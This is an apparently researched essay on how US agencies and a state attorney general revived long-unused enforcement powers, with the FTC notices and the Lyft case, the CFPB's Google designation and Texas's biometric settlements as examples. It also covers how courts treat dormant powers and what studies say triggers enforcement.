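In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a lower court had ordered a payday-lending business to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court ruled on April 22, 2021 that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act did not authorise such orders, and the FTC lost its usual way of getting money back for consumers. It could still seek refunds under Section 19, but where no FTC rule covered the conduct, it first had to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

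Chopra and Levine had proposed an alternative several months before the ruling, in an article that first appeared in late 2020, according to The National Law Review. They listed areas in which the FTC could use old orders immediately, starting with for-profit colleges, false claims about earnings, and fake online reviews. In October 2021 the FTC sent three sets of notices covering all three.

| Date | Subject | Recipients |
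|---|---|---|
| October 6 | Colleges' claims about jobs and earnings | 70 for-profit colleges |
| October 13 | Endorsements and reviews | More than 700 companies |
| October 26 | Money-making opportunities | More than 1,100 companies |

The FTC (2021) described the first set of notices as "resurrecting a dormant authority", and all five commissioners voted for it. Chopra led the press conference just before leaving for the CFPB, according to Mondaq. *Next Up* (McDowell, Villafranco and MacLeod, 2021) reported that the earnings notices went to Amazon, DoorDash, Lyft, Uber and almost every large direct-selling company.

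The FTC published the recipients' names but stressed that being listed did not suggest wrongdoing. The notices also relied on old law, and the cases behind the endorsement notice dated from 1941 to 1984, according to Millar and Marshall. Advertisers in 2021 therefore had to work out how rulings that predated social media applied to it.

### What the notices yielded

The FTC won its first penalties from a recipient of the earnings notice in a case against WealthPress, which sold trading advice and had told customers that they could "make $24,840 or more every single week". The case also relied on a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which carries its own penalties. Kelley Drye's *Two Firsts for FTC Civil Penalty Enforcement* describes the case as the first to obtain penalties under that law too. This makes it hard to tell how much the notice contributed, as it does in several later settlements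 where other laws or rules also entitled the FTC to money.

The October 2024 case against Lyft was the clearest test because its penalty depended on the notice alone. In 2021, when Lyft was short of drivers, it advertised high hourly pay, such as up to $34 in New Jersey, where the median was $25. The advertised figures were what the top fifth of drivers earned, including tips. Lyft also offered "earnings guarantees", such as $975 for 45 rides in a weekend. Many drivers expected a bonus of that size, but Lyft paid only the difference between the guarantee and what they had earned.

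The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) cited the letter of October 26, 2021 as evidence that Lyft knew the law. Lyft revised its guarantee advertisements in November 2021, but thousands of drivers still complained each month. The FTC announced that Lyft had agreed to pay $2.1 million and base its claims on what drivers typically earn, and that the commissioners had approved the settlement 3–2.

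### The dispute over fair notice

The two dissenters thought the FTC was stretching the statute, which requires "actual knowledge" that a practice is unlawful. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) argued that a summary of cases from 1941 to 1980, involving other products and other kinds of proof, could not give Lyft that knowledge. Holyoak also objected that sending one notice to thousands of companies and then fining them amounted to making a rule for the whole market. To write a rule against a deceptive practice, the FTC must show that the practice is widespread and explain the economic effects, but it can send a notice without doing either. She feared the tactic would make Congress less willing to trust the agency with new powers.

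Ferguson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the guarantees were deceptive but thought the "up to" hourly figures were not. He reasoned that "up to" marks a ceiling in ordinary English, and a fifth of drivers had reached it. The FTC had long accepted such claims if an "appreciable number" of people got the advertised result. In 2012 it began to expect that consumers would be likely to get that result, a change it announced in a press release and based on a survey about window advertisements.

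Khan (2024) replied in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* that the statute covers a practice whatever the product, and that Lyft's practice was an old one. She cited a 1971 FTC ruling against Universal Electric, which told people they could earn up to $400 a month selling radio and television tubes. She also cited a 1983 ruling against Sears, in which a judge rejected the argument that an earlier order had to condemn the same acts. Holyoak pointed out that the judge had still refused to decide the case without a trial, because what Sears knew was in dispute.

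Ferguson's point about the hourly claims seems the strongest of these objections, since a company can hardly learn a 2012 standard from a 1971 order. It does not help Lyft on the guarantees. Lyft had received tens of thousands of complaints about them, although knowing that drivers are confused is different from knowing that an advertisement is illegal. Because Lyft settled, no judge had to decide whether the notice was enough to show that Lyft knew its advertising was illegal.

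Ferguson became FTC chairman in January 2025. In 2026 the agency has sought penalties mainly under its telemarketing and business opportunity rules and the law on online subscriptions, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Enforcement Priorities*. It can seek those penalties without having to prove what a company learned from an FTC letter.

### The CFPB's power over risky companies

In an examination, CFPB staff read a company's records and report problems to its managers, who typically correct them, so the process is less adversarial than a lawsuit. Before 2010 federal officials examined only banks and credit unions. The Dodd-Frank Act extended examinations to all nonbank mortgage lenders, payday lenders and private student lenders, and to the larger companies in markets that the bureau defines by rule. The power that Chopra invoked covers other nonbank financial companies, and the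 bureau needs only reasonable cause to think that a company poses risks to consumers.

The catch-all let Chopra supervise a fast-growing company without first writing a rule for its industry. He said it would let the bureau "move as quickly as the market". According to the CFPB, the evidence for using it could come from consumer complaints, court rulings, whistleblowers or news reports. Under the 2013 procedures, a company receives notice and a chance to respond before the bureau decides whether to supervise it (Jones Day, *CFPB to Invoke "Dormant Authority" to Supervise Nonbank Fintech Companies*, 2022). Other nonbanks under its supervision don't get these steps, because the law subjects them to examination automatically.

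Chopra also changed the procedures so that the bureau could publish its decisions. Haynes Boone's *CFPB Invokes Dormant Authority to Examine Fintech Companies* (2022) notes that published decisions could serve as precedents. Publication would help other companies understand what counts as a risk. A company's customers and investors would also learn that a regulator considered it risky before any examination had taken place. The company could comment on what the bureau released, but the bureau made the final decision.

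Designations came slowly. In February 2024 the bureau published its first decision in a contested case, against World Acceptance, an instalment lender. In December 2024 it designated Google Payment Corp., Google's payments subsidiary, largely because of complaints about fraudulent and mistaken transfers. Google sued the same day, arguing that a product it no longer offered could not pose a risk. It had already closed its American service for sending money between individuals.

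The bureau answered that the statute covers past conduct too, and examiners could have learned something from how Google had handled the complaints. But the case was weak as a forecast of future harm. A case about a live product with the same record would have been a better first test against a large technology company.

President Trump dismissed Chopra on February 1, 2025. In May the bureau withdrew Google's designation, which ended the dispute before a judge could rule on how much evidence "reasonable cause" requires. In August it proposed limiting the power to cases where conduct was highly likely to cause consumers significant harm. Unlike Chopra's reading of the statute, which lasted only while he was director, such a rule would bind later directors until they formally repealed it.

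### Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Biometric identifiers are bodily features, such as fingerprints or the geometry of a face, that can identify a person. A 2008 Illinois law requires private companies to get consent before collecting them. Texas has a similar law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act. JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) dates its enactment to 2001, while most other accounts date it to 2009, probably because Texas moved an older provision into a new part of its business code that year.

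The Illinois and Texas biometric privacy laws differ mainly in who can sue. In Illinois, anyone whose biometric data a company has taken can claim damages of $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted recklessly or on purpose. In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Although the Texas penalties are larger, no attorney general used the law until 2022.

Facebook, now Meta, introduced face recognition around 2010. Its "Tag Suggestions" feature compared the faces in uploaded photographs with stored templates and suggested who the people were. Illinois users brought a class action in 2015. Facebook argued that they had suffered no real injury, but in 2019 a federal appeals court let the class proceed. The company agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million. In November 2021, it announced that it would end the feature.

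Texas sued Facebook in February 2022, after the Illinois plaintiffs had spent years establishing how its facial recognition feature worked and had shown that the company would rather pay a large sum than face a jury. Texas alleged that Facebook had captured biometric data "billions of times". It added claims under its general law on deceptive trade practices, the kind of consumer law that attorneys general have since applied to AI companies. Claims Journal's *Meta to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Facial Recognition Data Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the state also hired Keller Postman, a private firm that specialises in suing companies.

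Texas and Meta reached a deal in May 2024, weeks before trial, and announced it on July 30. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The Texas Attorney General called it the largest settlement any single state had obtained, and compared it with the $390 million that 40 states together had obtained from Google in 2022. The sum equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations at $25,000 each, so Meta could have faced a far larger verdict even if a jury had accepted only a small fraction of the violations the state alleged.

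Texas had also sued Google in October 2022 over face and voice data from its photo service and home devices. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025. The settlement also covered separate claims about location tracking and private browsing, so not all of the money can be attributed to the biometric law.

Meta had a weaker complaint about notice than Lyft did. It had some reason to feel ambushed, since Texas officials had watched the feature operate in public for more than a decade and sued after it had ended. But the Texas statute specifies the conduct and the condition for it, and a company that spent five years fighting the Illinois suit knew that its feature was legally risky. It is less clear whether a penalty designed for individual violations was meant to multiply across billions of photographs, and the settlement did not resolve this.

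### What set off each revival

The FTC's revival of the power needed both the article's plan and the loss in *AMG*. Khan and Holyoak both traced the notices to *AMG*. Khan wrote that the ruling was "what was new", and Holyoak that it had changed the power's appeal. They disagreed about most of the Lyft case, so their shared explanation is probably right. The ruling also helps explain the unanimous vote, which Chopra would have struggled to get while the FTC could still collect refunds under Section 13(b). But the ruling left the agency several other ways to seek money. The article explains why commissioners chose this one within six months and sent the notices to those industries.

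The CFPB had not lost a tool that it needed to replace. Financial technology companies had been growing for years, and an earlier director could have used the same complaints and news reports. The main change was the arrival of Chopra, who firmly believed that regulators should use the powers they already had. A successor undid this revival more easily than any of the others.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general since 2015, needed no new legal theory because others had already tested the case. The timing was useful to him, since he filed two weeks before a primary election in which he faced three challengers. The election may explain when he filed, but the state had a $1.4 billion case mainly because of earlier lawsuits by Illinois residents, who could sue for themselves.

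The three revivals also differ in what remains of them. The Texas settlements with Meta and Google stand, and companies collecting biometric data in the state now know that the attorney general will sue. The CFPB withdrew its designation of Google with a single order. The FTC's notices are harder to undo, because the companies that received them still know what they say and the old orders do not expire. A later commission could still seek penalties based on a 2021 letter, but if the company fought the case, the commission would have to overcome the objections that Holyoak and Ferguson raised over Lyft.

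## How courts treat a long-unused power

Merrill Lynch, Meta and Lyft all settled, so no judge had to decide whether a power's long disuse mattered. When companies fight, American courts almost never hold that a power has lapsed. They are more willing to find that it never existed, and they count the years of disuse as evidence of that.

### Salt and candy

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The FTC had ordered Morton, International Salt and 18 other producers to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had upheld the order. The companies reported that they had complied, and the matter rested for about four years. In September 1947 the FTC demanded far more detailed reports, including prices and terms of sale since January 1944. It relied on section 6 of the FTC Act, which lets it require "special reports" from corporations.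 It had not used that power to check compliance before. Morton and International refused, and the government sued each for $100 a day.

The two companies argued that section 6 only continued the fact-finding powers of the old Bureau of Corporations and had no place in enforcement. Statements by FTC officials gave this theory some support. The Court ruled for the FTC without dissent. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that long disuse "may call for close scrutiny" of whether a power exists. But he wrote that powers Congress has granted are "not lost by being allowed to lie dormant", because officials leave powers unused for lack of money, for convenience or because other work is more urgent. He added that an agency also cannot acquire a power by using it unchallenged. That principle worked against the FTC in *AMG Capital*, where the Court rejected its reading of section 13(b) despite decades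 of court-ordered refunds.

Jackson also set a lenient test for agency demands for information. He compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion. Under his test, a demand is lawful if the agency has authority over the subject, the request is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. Morton and International might have won a narrower order, but they had never asked the FTC for one.

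Nine years before the salt ruling, the Court closely scrutinized the FTC's claim of power in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941). Bunte made candy in Illinois and sold some of it there in "break and take" packages, in which chance decided how much the buyer received. The FTC had barred about 120 competitors from selling such packages across state lines, and it tried to stop Bunte's sales within Illinois because they hurt the out-of-state firms. The FTC Act then covered unfair methods of competition "in commerce", meaning interstate commerce.

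Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that authority Congress had actually granted could not "evaporate" through disuse. But the FTC had gone 25 years without claiming power over conduct "affecting" commerce, and in 1935 it had asked Congress for that power and failed to get it. Frankfurter reasoned that if officials who should have been alert to a power never asserted it, Congress probably never conferred it. Congress extended the FTC's authority to conduct "affecting" commerce in 1975, in the same law that created the Penalty Offense Authority.

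The two rulings are consistent. Section 6 clearly covered the salt reports, so the FTC did not lose the power to demand them by leaving it unused. Section 5 did not naturally cover a sale between two people in Illinois, and the FTC's history of not using it for such sales reinforced the doubt that it applied.

### Where disuse does end a law

Desuetude is the doctrine that a law lapses when people have long ignored it. Roman lawyers accepted it, and Scottish courts recognise it for Acts that the Scottish parliament passed before the 1707 union with England. English courts do not, so an English statute stays in force until Parliament repeals it.

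West Virginia is the notable exception in the United States to the rule that laws do not lapse through disuse. In a 1992 disciplinary case against a lawyer, its highest court held that a criminal law could lapse on three conditions. The law must forbid something that is not wrong in itself, people must have broken it openly and widely for a long time, and officials must have conspicuously declined to enforce it. Few of the powers in this history would meet all three, since deceiving customers and monopolising trade are not technical offences.

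The Supreme Court held in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) that failure to enforce a law neither changes nor repeals it. Local laws of 1872 and 1873 made it an offence for restaurants in Washington to refuse customers because of their race. Officials had ignored those laws for generations when the city prosecuted a cafeteria chain for turning away Black customers in 1950. Justice William Douglas wrote that repealing laws is a job for legislators.

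A company may also find it hard to challenge an idle power before it is used. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), patients and a doctor challenged Connecticut's 1879 ban on using contraceptives, and the Supreme Court declined to rule, largely because the state had started only one prosecution in more than 80 years. Within months, Connecticut prosecuted two people who ran a birth control clinic, and the Court struck down the ban in their case in 1965.

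### The major questions doctrine

Since 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court has grown more suspicious of large new uses of old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts observed that in each major questions case the government had claimed a broad power on an uncertain basis. The wording of the law might have covered that power, but the context gave judges reason to doubt that Congress meant it to.

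An early example concerned tobacco. The FDA could regulate "drugs", which Congress had defined to include articles intended to affect the functions of the body. Nicotine fits that definition, but the FDA had said for decades that it could not regulate cigarettes as they were ordinarily sold. It changed its position in 1996, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against it in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009.

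The Supreme Court applied the same suspicion to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014). The Clean Air Act requires permits for factories and power plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, and the EPA decided that greenhouse gases counted. Many ordinary buildings emit that much carbon dioxide, so the number of operating permits would have risen from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the agency could not change the statutory thresholds or require a permit because of greenhouse gases alone. He said the Court was sceptical when an agency discovered "an unheralded power" over much of the economy in an old statute. However, the EPA could still limit greenhouse gases from plants that needed permits for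 other pollutants. These plants produced about 83 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions from fixed sources, and the EPA's own plan would have covered 86 per cent.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a majority opinion of the Court named the major questions doctrine for the first time. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had always based them on equipment or practices that made individual plants cleaner. In 2015 it set limits that assumed the country would shift its generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court suspended the plan in 2016, and it never took effect. Six justices then ruled against the EPA, reasoning that it had claimed a power it had never before found in a seldom-used section, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar schemes.

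Since 1984, under *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if the agency had recently changed its mind. Separately from the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court removed this support for new readings in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for federal observers. The decision overruled *Chevron*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one that it adopted soon after the law passed and has held ever since. An official who applies an old law to a new industry for the first time can seldom point to such a long-held view.

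### The tariff ruling of 2026

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs. These included a duty of at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner, and the total on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 per cent. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

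On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The decision upheld a lower court's ruling against both sets of tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The statute had never been dormant. Since 1990 presidents had cited it in about four or five executive orders a year to freeze assets and block trade. But none had used it to impose a tariff, although several had imposed tariffs under other laws.

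Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes a sharp split among the six justices over the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine, noting that the government itself valued trade agreements linked to the tariffs at up to $15 trillion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, since Congress uses words such as "duty" when it delegates the power to tax imports, and normally caps the rate or the duration.

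All six, however, joined a passage that cites the *Bunte* candy case and treats the fact that no president had found this power in IEEPA as "strong evidence that it does not exist". A company can therefore use an agency's long failure to claim a power as evidence against that power, even before judges who reject the major questions doctrine.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh disputed this history in his dissent, citing the 10 per cent tariff that President Nixon put on most imports in 1971. Nixon's lawyers later defended it under an earlier law with the same words about regulating imports, and an appeals court accepted that argument in 1975, two years before Congress repeated the words in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also found it odd that a president could ban all imports from China but not impose a $1 tariff on them. The majority replied that Nixon had first relied on other laws, that his tariff lasted less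 than five months and that one specialised court's ruling could not settle the meaning of the words. So a single old use may not be enough to show that a power was established.

Kavanaugh would also have exempted foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine. Roberts refused to exempt tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power over them to Congress alone. Gorsuch thought the doctrine might have less force where the president has constitutional powers of his own. It is therefore still arguable how far the doctrine limits national security powers, including those that federal officials used against the AI company Anthropic in 2026. In domestic matters, courts have now applied the doctrine against presidents of both parties. King, Farah and Clark point out in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (2026) that conservatives had earlier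 used it to fight Biden's environmental policies.

### Fair notice

A company can concede that the law covers its conduct and still object that nobody could have known this at the time. The objection rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process and protects only past conduct.

In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency decisions against Fox and ABC without dissent, because neither network had fair notice that its broadcasts could be punished. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long treated a single swear word on live television as too brief to punish. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent, and it then condemned Fox for two awards shows broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC stations about $1.2 million for roughly seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 police drama. The Court left the FCC free to apply its policy to later broadcasts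 and did not decide whether the policy violated free speech.

*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, decided the same week, concerned overtime pay for drug company sales representatives. Companies had treated them as exempt for decades, and the Labor Department had never sued over it. In 2009 the department began to argue, in briefs supporting the employees, that they were not exempt. The Court refused to defer to this view, and five justices went on to reject it. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that after "a very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction" the risk of unfair surprise was acute. The ruling is about how much weight a court gives an agency's view and does not create a defence to a penalty, but companies cite it when an agency acts after years without enforcing a rule.

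A published warning usually defeats the argument that a company lacked notice. Almost nine months before its demand to the salt companies, the FTC had announced in the Federal Register that it might require further reports. An established legal test can also defeat this argument. In the Ripple case, Judge Torres rejected the company's fair-notice defence over its sales to institutions because decades of rulings on investment contracts were clear enough.

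### The questions in order

No court has combined these rulings into a single test, but a judge reviewing the use of a revived power could sensibly ask the questions in this order.

1. **Does the text cover the conduct?** If not, the case ends there. Even if the words fit, history and purpose can defeat the claim, as they did for the EU's new use of its merger law against Illumina.
2. **Is the claimed power vast?** If so, general words are not enough. Judges have found vastness in a $430 billion cancellation of student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people.
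3. **Did the agency long disclaim the power?** An express denial counts for more than silence, and a failed request to Congress counts for more still.
4. **Did the target have notice?** The answer usually affects how much a company owes for the past, and leaves the agency's power over future conduct intact.
5. **Is this a single case or a rule for an industry?** A rule covers more of the economy, which makes the claimed power look larger, and the agency normally has to invite public comment first.

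An agency is safer using such a power in a single case, but it can still lose. Although the FTC's order in *Bunte* bound only one candy maker, the Court considered what else the FTC's reading would allow and foresaw federal control over countless local businesses. The SEC fared better against Coinbase, which argued that the agency had claimed a vast new power over crypto. Judge Failla rejected that argument in March 2024 because she thought that the industry was not comparable in importance to energy or tobacco, and that the SEC was applying a familiar test to one company.

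### An invented case

Suppose a 1968 law lets a Federal Measures Office seek up to $5,000 for every bill that charges a customer for "any commodity or service by a false measure". The office has spent half a century checking fuel pumps and grocery scales. In 2027 it sues Tallyworks, which sells access to an AI model and charges by the word. From 2024 to 2026 the company's counter overstated usage by 10 per cent. Over those three years Tallyworks sent 2,000 customers a monthly bill, 72,000 bills in all, so the maximum penalty is $360 million.

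The text probably covers the conduct. Tallyworks can argue that a "measure" in 1968 meant a weight or a volume, but Congress also wrote "service", and services are not measured that way. The power is also not vast, because the office is only correcting bills, although the penalty is large for one company. The case would be different if the office claimed that "false measure" let it decide how accurate an AI model's answers must be.

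An agency's past statements can weaken its claim to a long-unused power. For example, its director might have told a Senate committee in 1994 that the law did not cover telephone companies that overcounted minutes, a real problem closely comparable to the one the agency now wants to address. After *Loper Bright*, a judge owes the agency's new reading no deference and can count the 1994 statement against it. But if the statute clearly grants the power, an official's mistake does not forfeit it under *Morton Salt*.

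Suppose the office published a bulletin in January 2026 stating that the law covered software billing. Tallyworks could argue that it had no notice in 2024 and 2025. If the judge agreed, only 24,000 bills would remain and the maximum penalty would fall to $120 million. The office would reply that anyone can understand a ban on false measures. Its reply would be much stronger if company emails showed that managers knew the counter was wrong.

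Finally, the office has sued one company over one counter, so the judge can rule narrowly. If the office had instead ordered every AI company to use a counter it approved, it would have needed authority to write rules, and the court would again have had to consider vastness, with much larger numbers involved. As things stand, the office would probably establish that it has the power but collect penalties only for the last year.

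### Do courts punish restraint?

In his *Bunte* dissent, Douglas argued that officials have a "host of practical reasons" for not using all their powers, and that their delay does not show that the need was absent. His objection has grown stronger as courts have given disuse more weight, because an agency that follows Ayres and Braithwaite's advice and keeps its harshest sanction in reserve is also building a record that a defendant can use against it. A cautious agency might respond by using every power early so that none goes unused. Kagan has added, in dissents from earlier major questions rulings, that Congress writes in broad terms because it cannot foresee what will need regulating.

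Gorsuch replies that Congress can grant a power that a court wrongly denied, but may never get back one that a court wrongly granted, because a president can veto the bill that would remove it. The record only partly supports him. Congress did eventually give the FTC and the FDA the powers that the Court had denied them, but it took 34 years for the FTC and nine for the FDA. Barrett, who voted with Gorsuch on the tariffs, objects that judges who reject the most natural reading of a law to protect Congress are making policy themselves.

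Frankfurter's version of the inference is the easiest to defend because it relies on officials having had reason to use a power and not using it. Candy makers sold within their own states throughout the FTC's first 25 years, and presidents who wanted tariffs kept using other laws. The inference is much weaker for a new technology, because officials could not have used the power against it before it existed. It is fairer to measure delay from when the conduct became common than from when the statute was passed. By that measure, the SEC acted promptly on The DAO's tokens, while Texas was slow to act on Facebook's face recognition.

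## Which conditions trigger enforcement, according to the evidence

Courts seldom hold that an idle power has lapsed, so it is mostly up to officials when to revive one. Individual cases suggest that new officials, new evidence and crises all influence the decision. Economists and political scientists have tested similar ideas on decades of records, but few studied dormant powers directly. Most counted an agency's cases or a country's new rules, so their findings apply to revivals only by analogy.

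### How a problem gets an agency's attention

Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, argue that congressional committees reward and punish agencies through budgets and appointments, and that officials, knowing this, follow the committees' wishes without being publicly told to. If so, an agency should start using a neglected power soon after the legislators who oversee it come to favor its use.

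Another theory starts from complaints. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". On patrol, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which takes considerable resources. With fire alarms, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies on its behalf. Legislators still have to respond to the alarm, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars know far less about when individual legislators choose to do so.

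In a 1984 book on how governments set their agendas, the political scientist John Kingdon described brief "policy windows", which open when people recognise a problem, somebody has already worked out a solution, and the politics are favourable. The FTC's use of its Penalty Offense Authority fits this theory well, since Chopra and Levine had published their plan for it months before the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual route to refunds. But windows are much easier to identify afterwards than in advance, so the theory is hard to disprove.

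### Senators and the FTC's choice of cases

In the 1970s the FTC sued the biggest oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict advertising to children. By 1979 its critics in Congress were calling it out of control. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, tested whether they were right.

Weingast and Moran measured the views of the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The ratings alone predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the ratings with the mix of cases the FTC brought between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer law of 1968, and a smaller share under older laws it had routinely enforced, which protected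 small businesses from price discrimination and regulated the labels on fur, wool and textiles.

They explained the clash of 1979 in the same way. Most of the rules that angered Congress that year had originated with earlier members of the subcommittee, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing the FTC for moving too slowly. The 1976 elections changed the subcommittee almost completely, and it shrank from fourteen senators to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The FTC had many proceedings under way and could not change direction as quickly.

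The study's strength is that it includes quiet years as well as busy ones. Its weakness is that consumer activism was growing nationally in the same period, so cases under a 1968 law would have become more common under almost any subcommittee. The estimates also stop just before the turnover of 1977, so the events of 1979 illustrate the theory but don't test it. The theory fits the FTC's retreat in the 1980s better than the decades that followed, when the penalty power stayed unused even though control of the Senate changed hands several times.

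Weingast and Moran explained persuasively why earlier observers had missed congressional committees' influence over agencies. A committee that controls an agency well rarely needs to hold a hearing, so a lack of hearings could indicate either control or neglect. The same was true of Australian regulators that never used their harshest sanctions. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* reports that when hearings do take place, they have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

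### Presidents, the economy and antitrust cases

The long record makes it harder to credit changes in antitrust enforcement to elections. *Are There Regimes of Antitrust Enforcement?* (1996), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, built an index from quarterly Justice Department data for 1890 to 1989. Enforcement was high from about 1910 to the mid-1960s, averaging almost twice its level in the low periods. By this index, the decline came some 15 years before President Reagan took office, though many people blame him for it.

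Particular presidents still matter for some kinds of case, and the number of cartel prosecutions has changed markedly between administrations. The economy matters too. Ghosal and Gallo (2001) examined its effect in *The cyclical behavior of the Department of Justice's antitrust enforcement activity*, using data for 1955 to 1994. Criminal antitrust cases tend to increase after a downturn, and one plausible reason is that cartels fall apart in bad times. If so, prosecutors bring more cases because they have more evidence, and they may be no more willing to prosecute than before.

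*Department of Justice Antitrust Enforcement*, by Dau-Schmidt, Gallo and colleagues, compiles the department's cases, remedies, sanctions and win–loss record from published summaries. Case counts like these are limited as evidence about dormant powers because they give a suit against ice sellers the same weight as one against Standard Oil.

*Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2017) comes closer to isolating a cause. It found that companies got more favourable merger reviews when they were based in the constituencies of powerful politicians who oversaw the antitrust agencies. To check that the politicians were responsible, the study examined cases where a politician left the post for reasons plausibly unrelated to mergers, as well as powerful politicians who had no authority over the agencies. Political influence can therefore lead officials to leave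 a power unused against some firms while they use it against others.

The second is Baker and colleagues' study of McKinley's assassination, which changed the president in 1901 but left the Sherman Act as it was. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists explain that such an accident is valuable because researchers can rarely separate the effect of a law from the effort officials put into enforcing it, which is hard to observe. However, this is only one event.

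### Crashes and scandals

In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), which covers three centuries, Banner attributes most new securities regulation in England and America to market crashes rather than new technology. New York passed the first significant American securities law in 1792 after a crash that year, and the federal securities acts followed the crash of 1929. No burst of regulation followed the invention of the telegraph or the telephone, though speculators adopted both as soon as they could.

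Banner's explanation is that the public has always half-suspected share trading of being a kind of gambling or fraud. While prices rise, too many people are making money for that suspicion to have much effect. When prices fall, trading's defenders go quiet or become critics. This would explain why Merrill's analysts were safe in 1999 and vulnerable in 2002, although Spitzer still needed the emails.

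The essay is a short history rather than a statistical test, and Banner admits that some crashes led to nothing. By his dates, share prices in eighteenth-century England fell in six periods, and Parliament considered new regulation during or soon after five of them. It apparently did nothing after the decline of 1758 to 1762.

A much larger study looked at company scandals instead of crashes. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) searched leading newspapers in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 and found 2,244 scandals, such as accounting fraud and embezzlement. It compared these with 1,081 new regulations, using a Granger causality test to check whether past scandals helped to predict new rules after accounting for past rules. A journal had accepted the study's plan before the researchers knew the results, so they could not adjust the design to make the findings more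 appealing.

Scandals predicted regulation across the whole sample, and in 14 of the 26 countries individually. But the link appears only between 1946 and the early 1970s, possibly because scandals and rules then became too frequent for the test to tell which came first. Scandals averaged 33 a year in the later period, compared with four before 1970. Regulation also predicted later scandals in 15 countries. Hail and his co-authors offer several explanations, including that firms move their misconduct beyond the new rules and that regulators need an explicit rule before they can identify wrongdoing.

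Both studies concern new rules rather than revived ones, and a legislature may even write a new law because officials left an old one unused. The SEC's budget follows a similar pattern and is more closely tied to enforcement. For more than 60 years it has tended to grow after weak stock markets and shrink after strong ones, so the agency has had the least money when the next fraud was most likely to be happening.

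### The Federal Reserve's mortgage power

A crisis can also revive a power too late for it to help. In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) after complaints about expensive home loans, many of them sold to elderly owners or in poor neighbourhoods. According to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024), HOEPA's restrictions covered only refinancing and home-improvement loans with very high fees or interest rates, such as a rate at least 10 percentage points above that on comparable government debt. But Congress also told the Federal Reserve to write rules against other loans it considered unfair, deceptive or abusive. Those rules would bind every mortgage lender, including independent companies that no federal agency regularly examined.

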